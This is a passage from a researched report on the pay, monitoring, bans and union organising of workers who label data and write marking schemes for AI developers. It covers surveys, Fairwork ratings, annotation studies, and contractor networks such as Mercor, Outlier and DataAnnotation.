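*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives more detailed figures for the United States. It reports a survey of 160 data workers between April and July 2025, with follow-up interviews with 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers, most often TELUS Digital, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

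The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly for food or medical care. Pay varied with the type of contract:

| Type of contract | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

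Many hours were unpaid. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce effective hourly pay to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. More than half of respondents also took unpaid qualification tests.

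Time limits can have the same effect. A TELUS Digital worker described checking videos for rule violations, with five minutes allowed for each. If a video took ten minutes, the worker was paid for only five, which halves the hourly rate and gives the worker a reason to skip most of the video.

The survey probably overstates how bad conditions are on average. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, after a trial run with union members, and people with complaints are more likely to answer that kind of invitation. The contractors' median is based on only 21 people. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their effective pay, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

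### Advertised rates for contractors

Rates in the contractor networks vary far more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. The job board calculated the median rate that each company advertised in each field:

| Field | Highest company median | Lowest company median |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
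| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

In the site's combined category for law, medicine and finance, the median hourly rate is $300 for Surge AI and $12 for Welo Data. The category is broad, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the work, which could range from specialist medical tasks done by doctors to checking simple financial text.

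Earnings depend on how much work a person gets as well as on the advertised rate. A role advertised at $150 an hour pays nothing to an applicant who fails the test, and $300 to someone who gets two hours of work. The rate card doesn't show how many people work in each role or for how many hours, so a company could advertise many well-paid roles and give most of its work to people in lower-paid ones.

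Even people with steady work may earn less than the advertised rate. Contractors told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier paid less once a task exceeded its time limit, and on some projects paid nothing if they had not finished when the extra time ran out. Workers estimated their effective pay at about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These individual estimates from memory are much weaker evidence than Hara and colleagues' logs, but the causes the workers describe match those in the US survey.

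Companies can also change pay rates while the work continues. Capital Brief's *'Slap in the face'* reports that contractors accused Appen of cutting their pay by as much as 90%. One North African translator described a drop from $24 an hour in September to $3.

### Fairwork's ratings and the companies' replies

Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, rates companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each category has two points, and a company can win the second only after the first. Fairwork (2025) rated 16 online platforms, some of which sell data work:

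| Platform | Score out of 10 | Point for paying for all completed work | Point for paying the local minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | Yes | No |
| Appen | 3 | No | No |
| Remotasks (Scale AI) | 2 | No | No |
| Clickworker | 1 | Yes | No |
| Mechanical Turk | 0 | No | No |
| Microworkers | 0 | No | No |

The minimum-wage test converts an hourly wage into a price per task. If the average worker completes A tasks an hour and the local minimum wage is M, the fair price is M / (0.83A). With a minimum wage of $12 and 60 tasks an hour, the fair price is 24 cents a task. It would be 20 cents without the 0.83, which allows for newcomers who work more slowly. At least 85% of workers must earn more than the resulting hourly amount.

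Fairwork awards points only when it finds clear evidence, so a missing point does not prove that a company treats workers badly. Scale AI called the assessment "overly subjective in key areas" and complained that it did not reflect all of the company's improvements, including base payments and a second project for people whose first had run out of work. The objection has some force for criteria such as whether a contract is clear, but less for pay, because Fairwork accepts aggregated earnings data as proof. Scale AI also told Silva that it has safeguards to keep earnings on Remotasks at or above local minimum wages. The company could demonstrate this by publishing earnings alongside all hours worked.

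Appen gave Fairwork evidence of a minimum-wage policy, but its score does not reflect this. It could not receive the minimum-wage point because it had missed the one for paying for all completed work. Appen later told Silva that it had introduced new rates so that every contributor gets at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Whether they do depends on which hours Appen counts. A Peruvian worker told Fairwork that she spent six to nine hours a day on Appen, including unpaid training, and aimed to earn $10 to $15. Her target works out to between $1.11 and $2.50 an hour, and on some days she made only $1 or $3.

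Fairwork also rates managed firms, using a separate set of principles. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian firm that offers labelling work to refugees, scored 6 out of 10. It employs some people directly and reaches others through partner organisations in Western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Alyanak and colleagues found that, when their fieldwork began in 2024, the firm did not monitor conditions at those partners well enough. The score reflects 14 changes the firm made during the assessment.

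One managed firm, Humans in the Loop, scored 6 and Prolific scored 5, but this doesn't show that managed firms are better. The two assessments used different criteria, and Humans in the Loop had cooperated closely with the researchers. Translated, a platform for freelance translators, scored 8, so a company can do well on these measures without employing its workers.

### Hours, illness and lost projects

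A good hourly rate does not provide a secure income if a worker's hours are unpredictable. Fairwork surveyed 776 platform workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025, and only 35% felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time. The sample was not representative and included designers and translators as well as data workers. About 31% had experienced non-payment and 38% late payment.

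Outlier's terms do not guarantee contractors any work. Some people stay up all night to take tasks as they appear. One contractor in Portugal received an alert about tasks at about one in the morning and found none left after waking up. Managed firms can offer steadier hours but do not always do so. Sama's workers, for example, have had short contracts and unpaid waits between projects.

Employment does not guarantee sick pay either. Some of the people who rate AI answers for Google work for GlobalLogic directly, while others work for one of at least seven subcontractors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that these subcontractors often hire people as temporary staff without paid holidays, or as contractors without any paid leave, including sick leave. Only 23% of the survey's respondents had health insurance through their employer. The Peruvian worker on Appen had no such cover when she tore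 her retina in 2023. She paid $300 for the first session of laser surgery and then earned nothing for two months.

Workers can also suddenly lose access to their accounts. In the US survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended his account before paying him the $20 to $30 he had earned over about three days. A US contractor returned to Outlier after a three-month suspension only because a manager who knew his work intervened.

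When a supplier loses a large client, both its employees and its contractors can lose work. Silva reports that one client may provide between 14% and 48% of a supplier's revenue. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, a year after US workers on the project won a pay rise. Appen lost about 30% of its revenue as a result and cut at least 100 direct employees. Nobody outside the company knows how many contractors lost work. After Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Google announced that it would leave Scale AI too. A month later, Scale AI said it would cut 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors.

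Employees can sometimes negotiate protection against sudden job loss. In 2024, workers at Accenture who supported Google's help service won a union contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay. Fairwork found no platform that bargained collectively with its workers.

Contractors have more freedom to choose their hours. Many value this highly, and it lets them fit the work around study, childcare or illness. About a third of respondents to the US survey had a disability, and several interviewees said they could not do an ordinary office job. But this freedom is limited when tasks appear at three in the morning and disappear within minutes. It also does not depend on being a contractor, since some TELUS Digital raters choose their own hours.

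### Form, country and skill

Comparing Sama's $1.32 to $2 an hour with the $2 on Mechanical Turk reveals very little about how the type of organisation affects pay, because the comparison is across countries. The $2 on Mechanical Turk was less than a third of the US federal minimum wage, while Sama's pay was, by the company's own account, more than double Kenya's minimum wage. Sama's figure was also take-home pay, whereas the Mechanical Turk figure was before tax and included some unpaid time.

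The rate card allows a partial check on how country affects pay, by comparing all roles with those open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the highest company median is 25 times the lowest worldwide but 12.5 times the lowest among US roles, so location seems to explain some of that gap. In the typical kind of work, however, the ratio is higher among US roles (4.35) than worldwide (3.8). Differences in tasks and required skills probably explain much of the remaining gaps, although companies may also pay different rates for the same work.

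Skill and task can affect pay more than whether the work comes through a marketplace or a managed firm. On Mechanical Turk, evaluating videos paid about eight times as much per hour as transcribing data, though both tasks were on the same site, under the same contract and without an employer. A lawyer who earns $141 an hour through a contractor network is mainly earning a lawyer's rate, and would probably expect a high salary from a managed firm too.

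The US survey comes closest to isolating the effect of contract type, since everyone worked in the same country and most did similar jobs. Full-time employees and contractors reported similar median hourly rates, at $21.00 and $20.50. But 56% of contractors were not paid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. If a contractor earning the median rate spends 30 hours on paid tasks and 5 on unpaid training, their effective pay falls to $17.57 an hour. The gap with an employee who earns $21.00 and is paid for training then grows from 50 cents an hour to $3.43.

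## Who controls the work, and who decides what a correct label is?

The client normally decides which labels are correct, whether it uses a marketplace or a managed firm. The two arrangements differ in how they make workers follow that decision and in what workers can do when it seems wrong. On a marketplace, the client and the site rely on task design, accuracy scores, refused payments and blocked accounts. In a firm, supervisors set targets, monitor the work and correct it in person.

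| What the worker wants to do | On a marketplace | In a managed firm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a task | Skip it and look for another, if there is one | Ask a manager for different work, possibly at some risk to the job |
| Question an instruction | Ask other workers, because there is often no way to reach the client | Ask the team lead, who can pass the question to the client |
| Appeal against a penalty | Depends on the site: Prolific can overturn a refusal to pay, but some sites block accounts without giving a reason | Complain to a manager, a union or, in some cases, a labour board or court |

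Two related studies describe these systems in detail. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is based on observations of labelling firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia in mid-2019. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) compares a firm in Buenos Aires with three platforms that people in Venezuela used. Several interviewees have the same code names in both studies, so the Argentine firm appears to be the same one and the findings are not fully independent.

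### Scores and bans on platforms

Miceli and Posada joined the three platforms, did some of the tasks, and interviewed workers they found mainly through Facebook and Discord groups. The platforms scored workers automatically by showing them the same item again and penalising a different answer, by using gold questions, and by comparing each answer with those of other workers and treating the most common one as correct.

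Every platform worker in the study reported frequent bans from tasks after poor scores. One man, Juan, lost access to his account and the money in it. He believed his accuracy had been high. He could have asked for a reason in the platform's chat channel, but he thought asking questions there also led to bans. He opened a second account with the same email address, worked for a week, and lost that account and its earnings too. Without the platforms' support, the researchers could not check his score or find out why the platform had banned him.

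Minimum payout rules made bans more costly for workers. The platforms paid workers only after they had earned between $5 and $12, and average earnings were about $20 a week. A worker banned just below the minimum could therefore lose from a quarter to more than half of an average week's income.

Although platform workers were allowed to refuse any task they disliked, many had little choice in practice. One worker, Carolina, wanted to pick the best-paid tasks, but the platform limited which tasks it offered in Venezuela, so she took whatever would get her to the payment threshold. The right to refuse tasks is much more useful to workers who have another source of income.

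None of the three platforms let workers add a label or suggest a change to the existing ones. One did let workers comment on the search results they were assessing. Another employed Latin American coaches, who taught the instructions in week-long unpaid courses, so there was human supervision there too.

### Supervision in firms

The Argentine firm, which Miceli and Posada call Alamo, paid about 400 young people from poor neighbourhoods a regular salary, equal in 2019 to the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. Team leaders and reviewers checked the work, and a separate department measured each person's output. The firm sometimes passed individual scores to clients. All the Alamo workers in the study were satisfied with their jobs overall, though many were comparing them with informal cleaning or construction work.

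One Alamo project shows how hard it can be for an employee to refuse a task. An online retailer wanted software that could detect fake identity documents, so it asked workers to photograph their own documents and those of relatives, then make altered versions. Some workers were uneasy, and managers had to reassure them without revealing much about the client's plans, because the firm had signed a confidentiality agreement. All the workers signed consent forms, but it is hard to know how freely someone consents when their manager is asking and they need the salary.

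Employees could ask about the instructions. Alamo's managers helped the retailer write them and answered workers' questions, and the firm held several briefings for large projects. It also recorded every change the client requested, so it could prove it had followed the instructions if the client later complained. These records could protect workers from blame when a client changed its mind. But workers' wider concerns had to pass through several managers and rarely reached the client.

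Workers who have a supervisor may still not be free to ask questions. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that by May 2025, content moderators at GlobalLogic, the Hitachi subsidiary whose staff rate AI answers for Google, had to stay 97% accurate but could not ask each other too many questions. Together, these rules seem likely to make the labels worse, since a moderator who is unsure has to guess.

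### How the client's categories reach the label

Miceli and colleagues studied who decides what an image shows. They spent several weeks at the two firms and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at firms in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labels. At the two firms they visited, unclear cases went up the hierarchy until somebody asked the client. When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, people at every firm said, in one form or another, that it meant doing what the client expects.

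In Sofia, annotators for a labelling firm outlined car damage in photographs and classified its type and severity. The firm's founder thought the client was building an app for insurance claims. Ali, who briefed the annotators and checked their work, did not know what the labels were for and had not asked. When annotators' labels differed visibly, he called them into the office to work on the images together. The founder considered these "alignment meetings" essential because she thought most errors came from people understanding the task differently rather than from laziness.

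In Buenos Aires, the researchers observed a team labelling data for a potential client who had left the categories open. The client had given several firms the same video of a petrol station and asked them to count and classify the vehicles. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether police cars needed their own category. The quality analyst encouraged them to imagine what the client would value most. One reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and then concluding that the mistake was hers.

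In the third, more sensitive project, a client wanted annotators in Sofia to label faces by sex, age group and ethnicity for facial recognition on mobile phones. The ethnic categories were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. About 98% of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East, but the list had no separate category for them. Ali found the task easy and said no annotator had asked him a question about it. However, he thought the category "woman" began at 15, while the client had set it at 16.

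Miceli and colleagues interpret this as symbolic power, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to make one's own categories seem natural. They argue that workers rarely challenged the categories because they had come to see the client as knowing best. The observations also fit simpler explanations. Workers may have agreed with most of the labels, or may have been reluctant to criticise a client in an interview. In Sofia, limited English also made it hard for many annotators to give detailed answers.

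Deferring to the client makes sense for some tasks but not others. A client building a car-insurance app is entitled to decide how deep a scratch must be to count as severe. But it can't decide what a stranger's ethnicity is, and labellers trained to give the same answer from a photograph can be consistently wrong.

### Mistakes in the instructions

For the later study, Miceli and Posada analysed 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients between 2019 and 2021. Many of the categories reflected life in the United States. "Foreign language" meant anything except English, and the examples of a "mail truck" were all from the US Postal Service. A Venezuelan worker said that most of her mistakes on one project were with parts of a bathroom, because the client's names for them differed from hers.

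Some of the instructions seem wrong by any ordinary standard. One task asked workers to decide whether images were racist, but the client's rules did not count content such as a meme of cartoon figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven. A worker on another task said that its rules did not treat "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and that a Latin American labeller who disagreed would lose points. In both cases, a worker with better judgement than the client would have scored lower.

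Other instructions were incomplete. A client labelling street scenes had a rule for pedestrians sitting on the ground or a bench but none for people lying down, and had to add one later. Workers often notice such gaps first because they see thousands of images. But on most of these platforms they had no way to tell the client. Many tasks also came with warnings, such as a threat to ban anyone whose answers were inaccurate, which gave workers a reason to stay quiet.

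High accuracy figures would not reveal any of these faults. A supplier that enforces instructions very well will also reproduce the client's mistakes more faithfully.

### An item on which 60% of raters agree

For some questions, the client cannot find the right answer just by writing better instructions. Suppose 100 attentive people read a post, and 60 call it offensive while 40 do not. Two picked at random would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and a client reading a quality report might take that for careless work. If the client bought five labels and took the majority, the result would be "offensive" about 68% of the time, so it would depend partly on who happened to take the task.

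A managed firm can remove this variation. The client rules that the post is offensive, the team lead explains the rule, and agreement rises to 100%. The data then no longer shows that 40% of people saw the post differently.

A website that has to decide whether to remove the post has good reasons to want a uniform standard. Two users who write the same words can fairly expect the same treatment, and if the site has a written rule, they can challenge it. A labeller who applies a personal standard makes the site's decisions unpredictable. Discussion can also clear up real misunderstandings, as it did when OpenAI's researchers talked through their judgements of summaries. Recent projects such as the D2VBench test of chatbots have applied a single standard even to moral questions.

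The case for recording disagreement is that a single label makes this post look the same as one that 98 out of 100 people find offensive. If the site had both percentages, it could remove the second post automatically and send the first to a moderator.

The percentages are especially useful if the people who disagree have something in common. For example, suppose 80% of one group find the post offensive but only 20% of another group do, and two-thirds of the raters belong to the first group. The overall figure is then 60%. A client that recruited only from the first group would find that most raters call the post offensive. A client that recruited only from the second would find that most don't, and neither client would know that the result depended on which group it had asked.

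Chatbot training has the same problem. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, above B's. If a trained team always chooses A, the reward model learns a much larger gap, as though nobody could reasonably prefer B.

But recording the split does not ensure that the chatbot reflects it. Training favours high-scoring answers, so a small lead in score can have a large effect. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, and the penalty for moving away from that model has a weight of 0.1. Under the standard formula, A's lead of 0.41 makes the odds of A over B e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives answer A about 98% of the time. A developer that wants to serve the other 40% has to take a further step with the data, such as training the model to offer both answers or to adapt to the user.

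Recording disagreement also costs more. With ten raters, the measured share for this post could easily fall between 30% and 90%. With 100 raters, the range narrows to about 50–70%, but the client has to pay for 100 labels instead of the one a trained team might supply.

The client also has to separate disagreement from noise, and can do so by asking the same people again. If 60% firmly believe the post is offensive and 40% that it is not, nearly everyone will repeat their first answer. If everyone is unsure and leans 60–40 towards "offensive", they will give the same answer again only about half the time. Real results are likely to fall between the two, as they did in the memory study described earlier.

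A marketplace does not necessarily preserve differences of opinion better than a managed firm. Its workers may come mostly from a few countries, and a site that treats the majority answer as correct penalises workers who disagree. The Venezuelan workers responded by sharing guides for matching the majority answer. Their labels would then look like independent opinions, even though many followed the same advice.

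The right choice depends on what the client wants the labels for. Coyne distinguishes labellers who apply the developer's judgement from those who provide evidence of what others think. A moderation team enforcing a published rule does the first, while people choosing the better chatbot answer may be doing the second. A client can also keep every individual answer and record its own ruling separately, which gives it a uniform standard without deleting the disagreement. Miceli and colleagues recommend documenting who chose the categories and who settled disputes, which would let later users see which labels rest on a ruling.

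### Organising without a shared employer

Workers who cannot change the instructions or appeal against a ban on their own have tried to do so together. On Mechanical Turk, they used Turkopticon, a website and browser add-on, to rate clients on matters such as pay, fairness and speed of payment, and to check those ratings before accepting a task. The ratings helped workers avoid bad clients but could not force a client to pay. They probably also put only limited pressure on pay rates, since Dube and colleagues found that even substantial pay cuts drove few workers away.

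The Venezuelan workers' online groups had a similar role. Members warned each other about broken tasks that marked correct work as wrong, and translated English instructions into Spanish. Such groups make the work more bearable and can improve the labels, but they have no employer to negotiate with.

In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association brings together workers from many companies. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that 339 people joined in its first week. The association offers legal help with disputes over pay and dismissal, and wants collective agreements with the intermediaries between labellers and AI developers. It has been drafting a code of conduct for employers with the labour ministry, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. In June 2026 it joined other groups in calling for an international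 convention on platform work, according to The Standard (2026).

Its president, Joan Kinyua, told the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that publicly naming companies such as Meta has worked where laws have not. Workers can do this only if they know who the client is and are free to say so. The association therefore also wants an end to harsh confidentiality agreements, according to 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*. Kinyua adds that labellers could give better feedback if they knew what they were building, which gives clients a practical reason to be more open. Speaking up is still risky, and one member told Computer Weekly that she lost her job after raising complaints on behalf of others.

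### Does a shared employer help?

Workers who share an employer have common complaints, a way to find each other and someone to bargain with. Data workers at Alamo, who had been contractors, organised and won permanent jobs with a fixed salary. They later gained the right to work from home, though the pandemic probably helped.

On 21 January 2025, unionised raters at GlobalLogic used the company's social channels to send all 1,800 of their colleagues a survey about pay and conditions, according to Fraizer. Marketplace workers would find it harder to reach all their peers. Two weeks after the survey, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. In a recording, a manager encouraged staff to share jokes and memes but said pay and benefits were matters for private conversation.

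One of the organisers, Ricardo Levario, complained to Hitachi and lost his job the following Monday. The company told him he had broken the new policy. Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that Levario's union had filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. The complaint alleged that GlobalLogic had fired him for starting conversations about wages. Another organiser, Michael Bailey, was fired after he shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting with union members. A third worker lost her job after warning colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

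GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google replied that the raters were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. Google also told Eidelson that it expects suppliers to treat workers fairly and audits them against its code of conduct. The campaign continued after Levario's dismissal, and union membership tripled. But in May 2025 the labour board had too few members to decide cases, so the dismissed workers had little hope of a quick remedy.

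In November 2025, Covalen, Meta's contractor in Dublin, announced 420 job losses, which it later reduced to about 300. The cuts mainly affected AI annotators, according to Eurofound's *Covalen* (2025). Workers went on strike in January 2026. The Communications Workers' Union's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026) lists demands on union recognition, pay, redundancy terms, fairer sick leave and real options for remote work.

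Covalen was offering only the legal minimum, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes as two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one more week, capped at €600 a week. Someone with three years' service would get at most €4,200, and anyone with less than two years would get nothing. The union accused the company of dismissing some people shortly before they reached two years. Covalen told The Irish Times that it had moved 108 people to other roles, respected the right to strike and remained committed to "direct and meaningful dialogue" with staff (*Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies*, 2026). That did not meet the strikers' main demand, which was for the union to negotiate for them.

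Both cases suggest that a shared employer makes organising easier but does not necessarily give workers much bargaining power. The employer can also dismiss organisers and close the channels they use. Even at Covalen, only about 15% of a Dublin workforce of roughly 2,000 were union members in May 2026, when The Journal put membership at more than 300. Both disputes are well known, so they cannot show how often organising succeeds or fails across the industry.

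Another difficulty is that the employer may not control the money or the amount of work. Fraizer reports that raters at each of Google's seven to ten AI contractors would probably have to bargain separately, and that Google could end its contract with any of them. Covalen's workers faced this problem again in April 2026, when the company put about 700 more jobs at risk. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) links the cuts to Meta's plan to rely less on outside suppliers. In May, union members protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters. RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* (2026) reports that Meta said it would use fewer outside suppliers as it introduced more advanced AI systems, while Covalen said it was consulting and supporting the affected teams.

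## Are companies that hire experts by the project marketplaces or firms?

Contractor networks such as Mercor select and supervise workers much as managed firms do, but the workers are independent contractors who aren't paid when idle, as on a marketplace. These networks have grown because AI developers now want long pieces of expert work, which open marketplaces are poorly equipped to check.

### From short labels to expert work

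Dzieza (2026) dates the change to around early 2025 in *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Until then, developers had mainly trained chatbots on example answers and ratings from thousands of people. The chatbots sounded convincing but were often too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code works. Nobody had a similar test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write detailed marking schemes for such work.

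Besides writing and reviewing these schemes, people may write an ideal answer or explain every step that led to it. Some clients want marking schemes only for requests their current model fails, which workers call "stumpers". These become harder to find as the models improve. A linguist who had been submitting three or four marking schemes a week struggled to submit one by late 2025, because the model could find the right papers on even very obscure theories. The project ended soon afterwards.

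In its most elaborate projects, Mercor asks a team of bankers, lawyers or consultants to act out a workplace. The team gets email accounts and calendars and produces a hundred or more documents about an invented business decision, such as whether a mining company should start building data centres. A second team then uses this simulated office to set tasks that a model cannot do, and writes the marking schemes.

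A majority vote cannot combine marking schemes or written summaries. Suppose a scheme takes an expert four hours at $50 an hour. Three independent versions would cost $600, and the client would still have to choose one. One version plus an hour's review by a second expert would cost $250. But the reviewer needs to be able to send the draft back to its writer, and somebody has to manage the exchange.

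Developers also want knowledge that companies will not sell them. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told a conference in October 2025 that AI developers use his company to reach former employees of investment banks, consultancies and law firms (Zeff, 2025, *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*). A bank has little reason to help build a model that could do its work, but a former employee may be willing to.

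Some workers still produce short labels. Dzieza met a former tutor who marked, to the millisecond, when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking. However, some companies have cut back on generalists. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Elon Musk's xAI dismissed more than 500 labellers in September 2025 to concentrate on better-paid specialists, and that Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors the following month.

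### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, with a notice that the change would not affect existing users. In late August, Amazon announced that the site would close permanently on 30 September, giving clients and workers about five weeks to prepare.

Clients kept the usual 30 days to review finished work, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Because of the closure, clients of two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, can no longer send labelling or review jobs to Mechanical Turk workers.

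Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk, saying only that it decided after an assessment. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, said the site had been declining for years as Amazon put fewer resources into it and workers moved to competitors (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). TechSpot (2026) also points to newer competitors and AI-based platforms, and The Next Web adds that machines can now do many of the tasks that once needed people. These explanations are plausible and could all be true, but Amazon has not confirmed any of them or said how many workers were still active.

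Pawloski said that a few workers still used the site full-time and that some insurance and travel companies were hurrying to find a replacement. Other marketplaces, including Prolific, Toloka and Microworkers, remain open.

### How a Mercor project works

Mercor started in 2023 as a jobs platform that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it moved into that business. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025.

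An applicant uploads a CV, takes an AI interview based on it and submits a form. This takes an estimated 20 to 30 minutes, according to a Mercor advertisement on Canada's Job Bank. Katya (a pseudonym), a writer whom Dzieza interviewed, spoke on camera to an AI called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her career. She received an offer a few weeks later. She later applied for dozens of projects and got three.

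Successful applicants sign a contract and pass a background check, which Mercor says typically takes one to two weeks. They also install Insightful, a program that records their working time. Mercor then gives them a document with the project's instructions and contacts, and adds them to a Slack group chat. Many projects begin with a video call, and people who miss it may not be able to continue. Katya's second offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, and the call was due 45 minutes after she signed.

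On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote requests, ideal answers and marking schemes. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Supervisors referred to the AI developer only as "the client". Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

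Mercor says that if work is not good enough, a reviewer will explain the problem, let the worker correct it and check it again. Workers who do not improve may lose their place on the project, but they keep their pay for the hours they worked. This is safer for the worker than a marketplace where the client can refuse to pay for a bad result.

The protection applies to hourly contracts, which are the most common kind. Mercor also offers contracts that pay a fixed sum for a set of finished items, typically marking schemes. Workers on these contracts receive nothing until Mercor has approved every item, and the contract may be cancelled without notice if the client changes its plans.

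When a project pauses, everyone's weekly limit drops to zero hours, with no set date for a restart. Mercor gives notice of a project's end "whenever possible", and contractors must then apply for other work. Mercor's support staff cannot overturn a decision to remove someone. Dzieza's interviews cannot establish how often projects stop suddenly, but under these rules contractors have little protection when they do.

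### Monitoring and time limits

While the timer is running, Insightful takes a few screenshots an hour and records signs of activity. Mercor says this confirms the hours are real and that the person it hired is doing the work. Mercor can deduct idle time from a worker's pay, but only after a human reviewer has looked at the evidence. The worker has until the end of the next pay period to dispute the deduction. Mercor warns that workers whose hours it reduces should not expect to stay on the project.

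The program's records are incomplete when people hide how long they work. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a reality television show, told Dzieza that some colleagues disappeared from the project the day after admitting they had gone over the target time. He began switching off the timer while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when a task took too long.

Another worker, a retail expert, had eight hours to design a request that a model would fail. The target later fell to five hours and then to 3.5. Someone who still needed eight hours but recorded only 3.5 would earn 44% of the stated hourly rate. When workers leave hours unrecorded, the company also underestimates how long the work takes and could set the next target too low.

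The retail expert instead turned off Insightful, asked chatbots for help, and used another chatbot to make the result sound more human. Tight limits can therefore encourage the AI use that monitoring is supposed to prevent. The problem extends beyond Mercor. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI.

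### Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake

Three of Mercor's main competitors also hire people by the project. Surge AI runs a site called DataAnnotation, and Scale AI runs Outlier. Handshake, a job-search site for people early in their careers, began offering its users AI training work in 2025.

| Network | Who may join | Who supervises | How pay is set | Who bears idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataAnnotation (Surge AI) | Graduates and specialists; Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators and recording artists | Workers take tasks from an online dashboard, with little explanation if the tasks stop | Advertised rate for the role | The contractor |
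| Outlier (Scale AI) | Mostly graduates; Scale AI says it has more than 700,000 | Managers, with software that times each task | Hourly rate, which may fall or stop once a task exceeds its time limit | The contractor |
| Handshake AI | Job seekers, including users of its careers site | – | Advertised rate for the role | The contractor |

Dzieza does not describe how Handshake supervises people, but a senior employee at a major data company told him that every supplier avoids making promises to its workers about future work.

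On DataAnnotation, people may not learn that they have been dismissed. A Texan with a master's degree in divinity was teaching voice models to answer with suitable emotion, for example when a user's dog had died. One morning he found no tasks on his dashboard, and the support button no longer worked. He never found out whether he had done something wrong. This happens often enough that workers call it "the dash of death".

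Moving between networks may not provide steady work either. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to Longreads (2026). On some, she waited in a round-the-clock video call to discuss her work with a reviewer. A project can evidently combine close supervision with sudden dismissal.

Other companies have similar rules. Turing's *Project Offboarding* lists changes in scope or budget among the reasons a project may close, and bars people from returning to a project after they are removed. According to iMerit's *Project Release and Termination*, the labelling company may release members of its Scholars programme when a project shrinks, but this does not necessarily prevent them from joining another.

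### Musen and Nova

In early November 2025, Mercor ended a large project for Meta, code-named Musen, and offered the workers similar tasks for less money. Contractors on Musen reviewed short videos from Facebook and Instagram to train AI to recognise people and products, according to Forbes (2025). Some also compared answers from different models. Contractors earned $21 an hour, and more than 5,000 worked on the project at its peak.

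The Musen project had been running for several months, with frequent pauses. In October, managers told contractors that it would probably continue until at least December. Then Mercor emailed them to say the project was ending because of "project scope changes", and they lost access to Slack. Within hours, Mercor invited them to join a new project, Nova, for $16 an hour.

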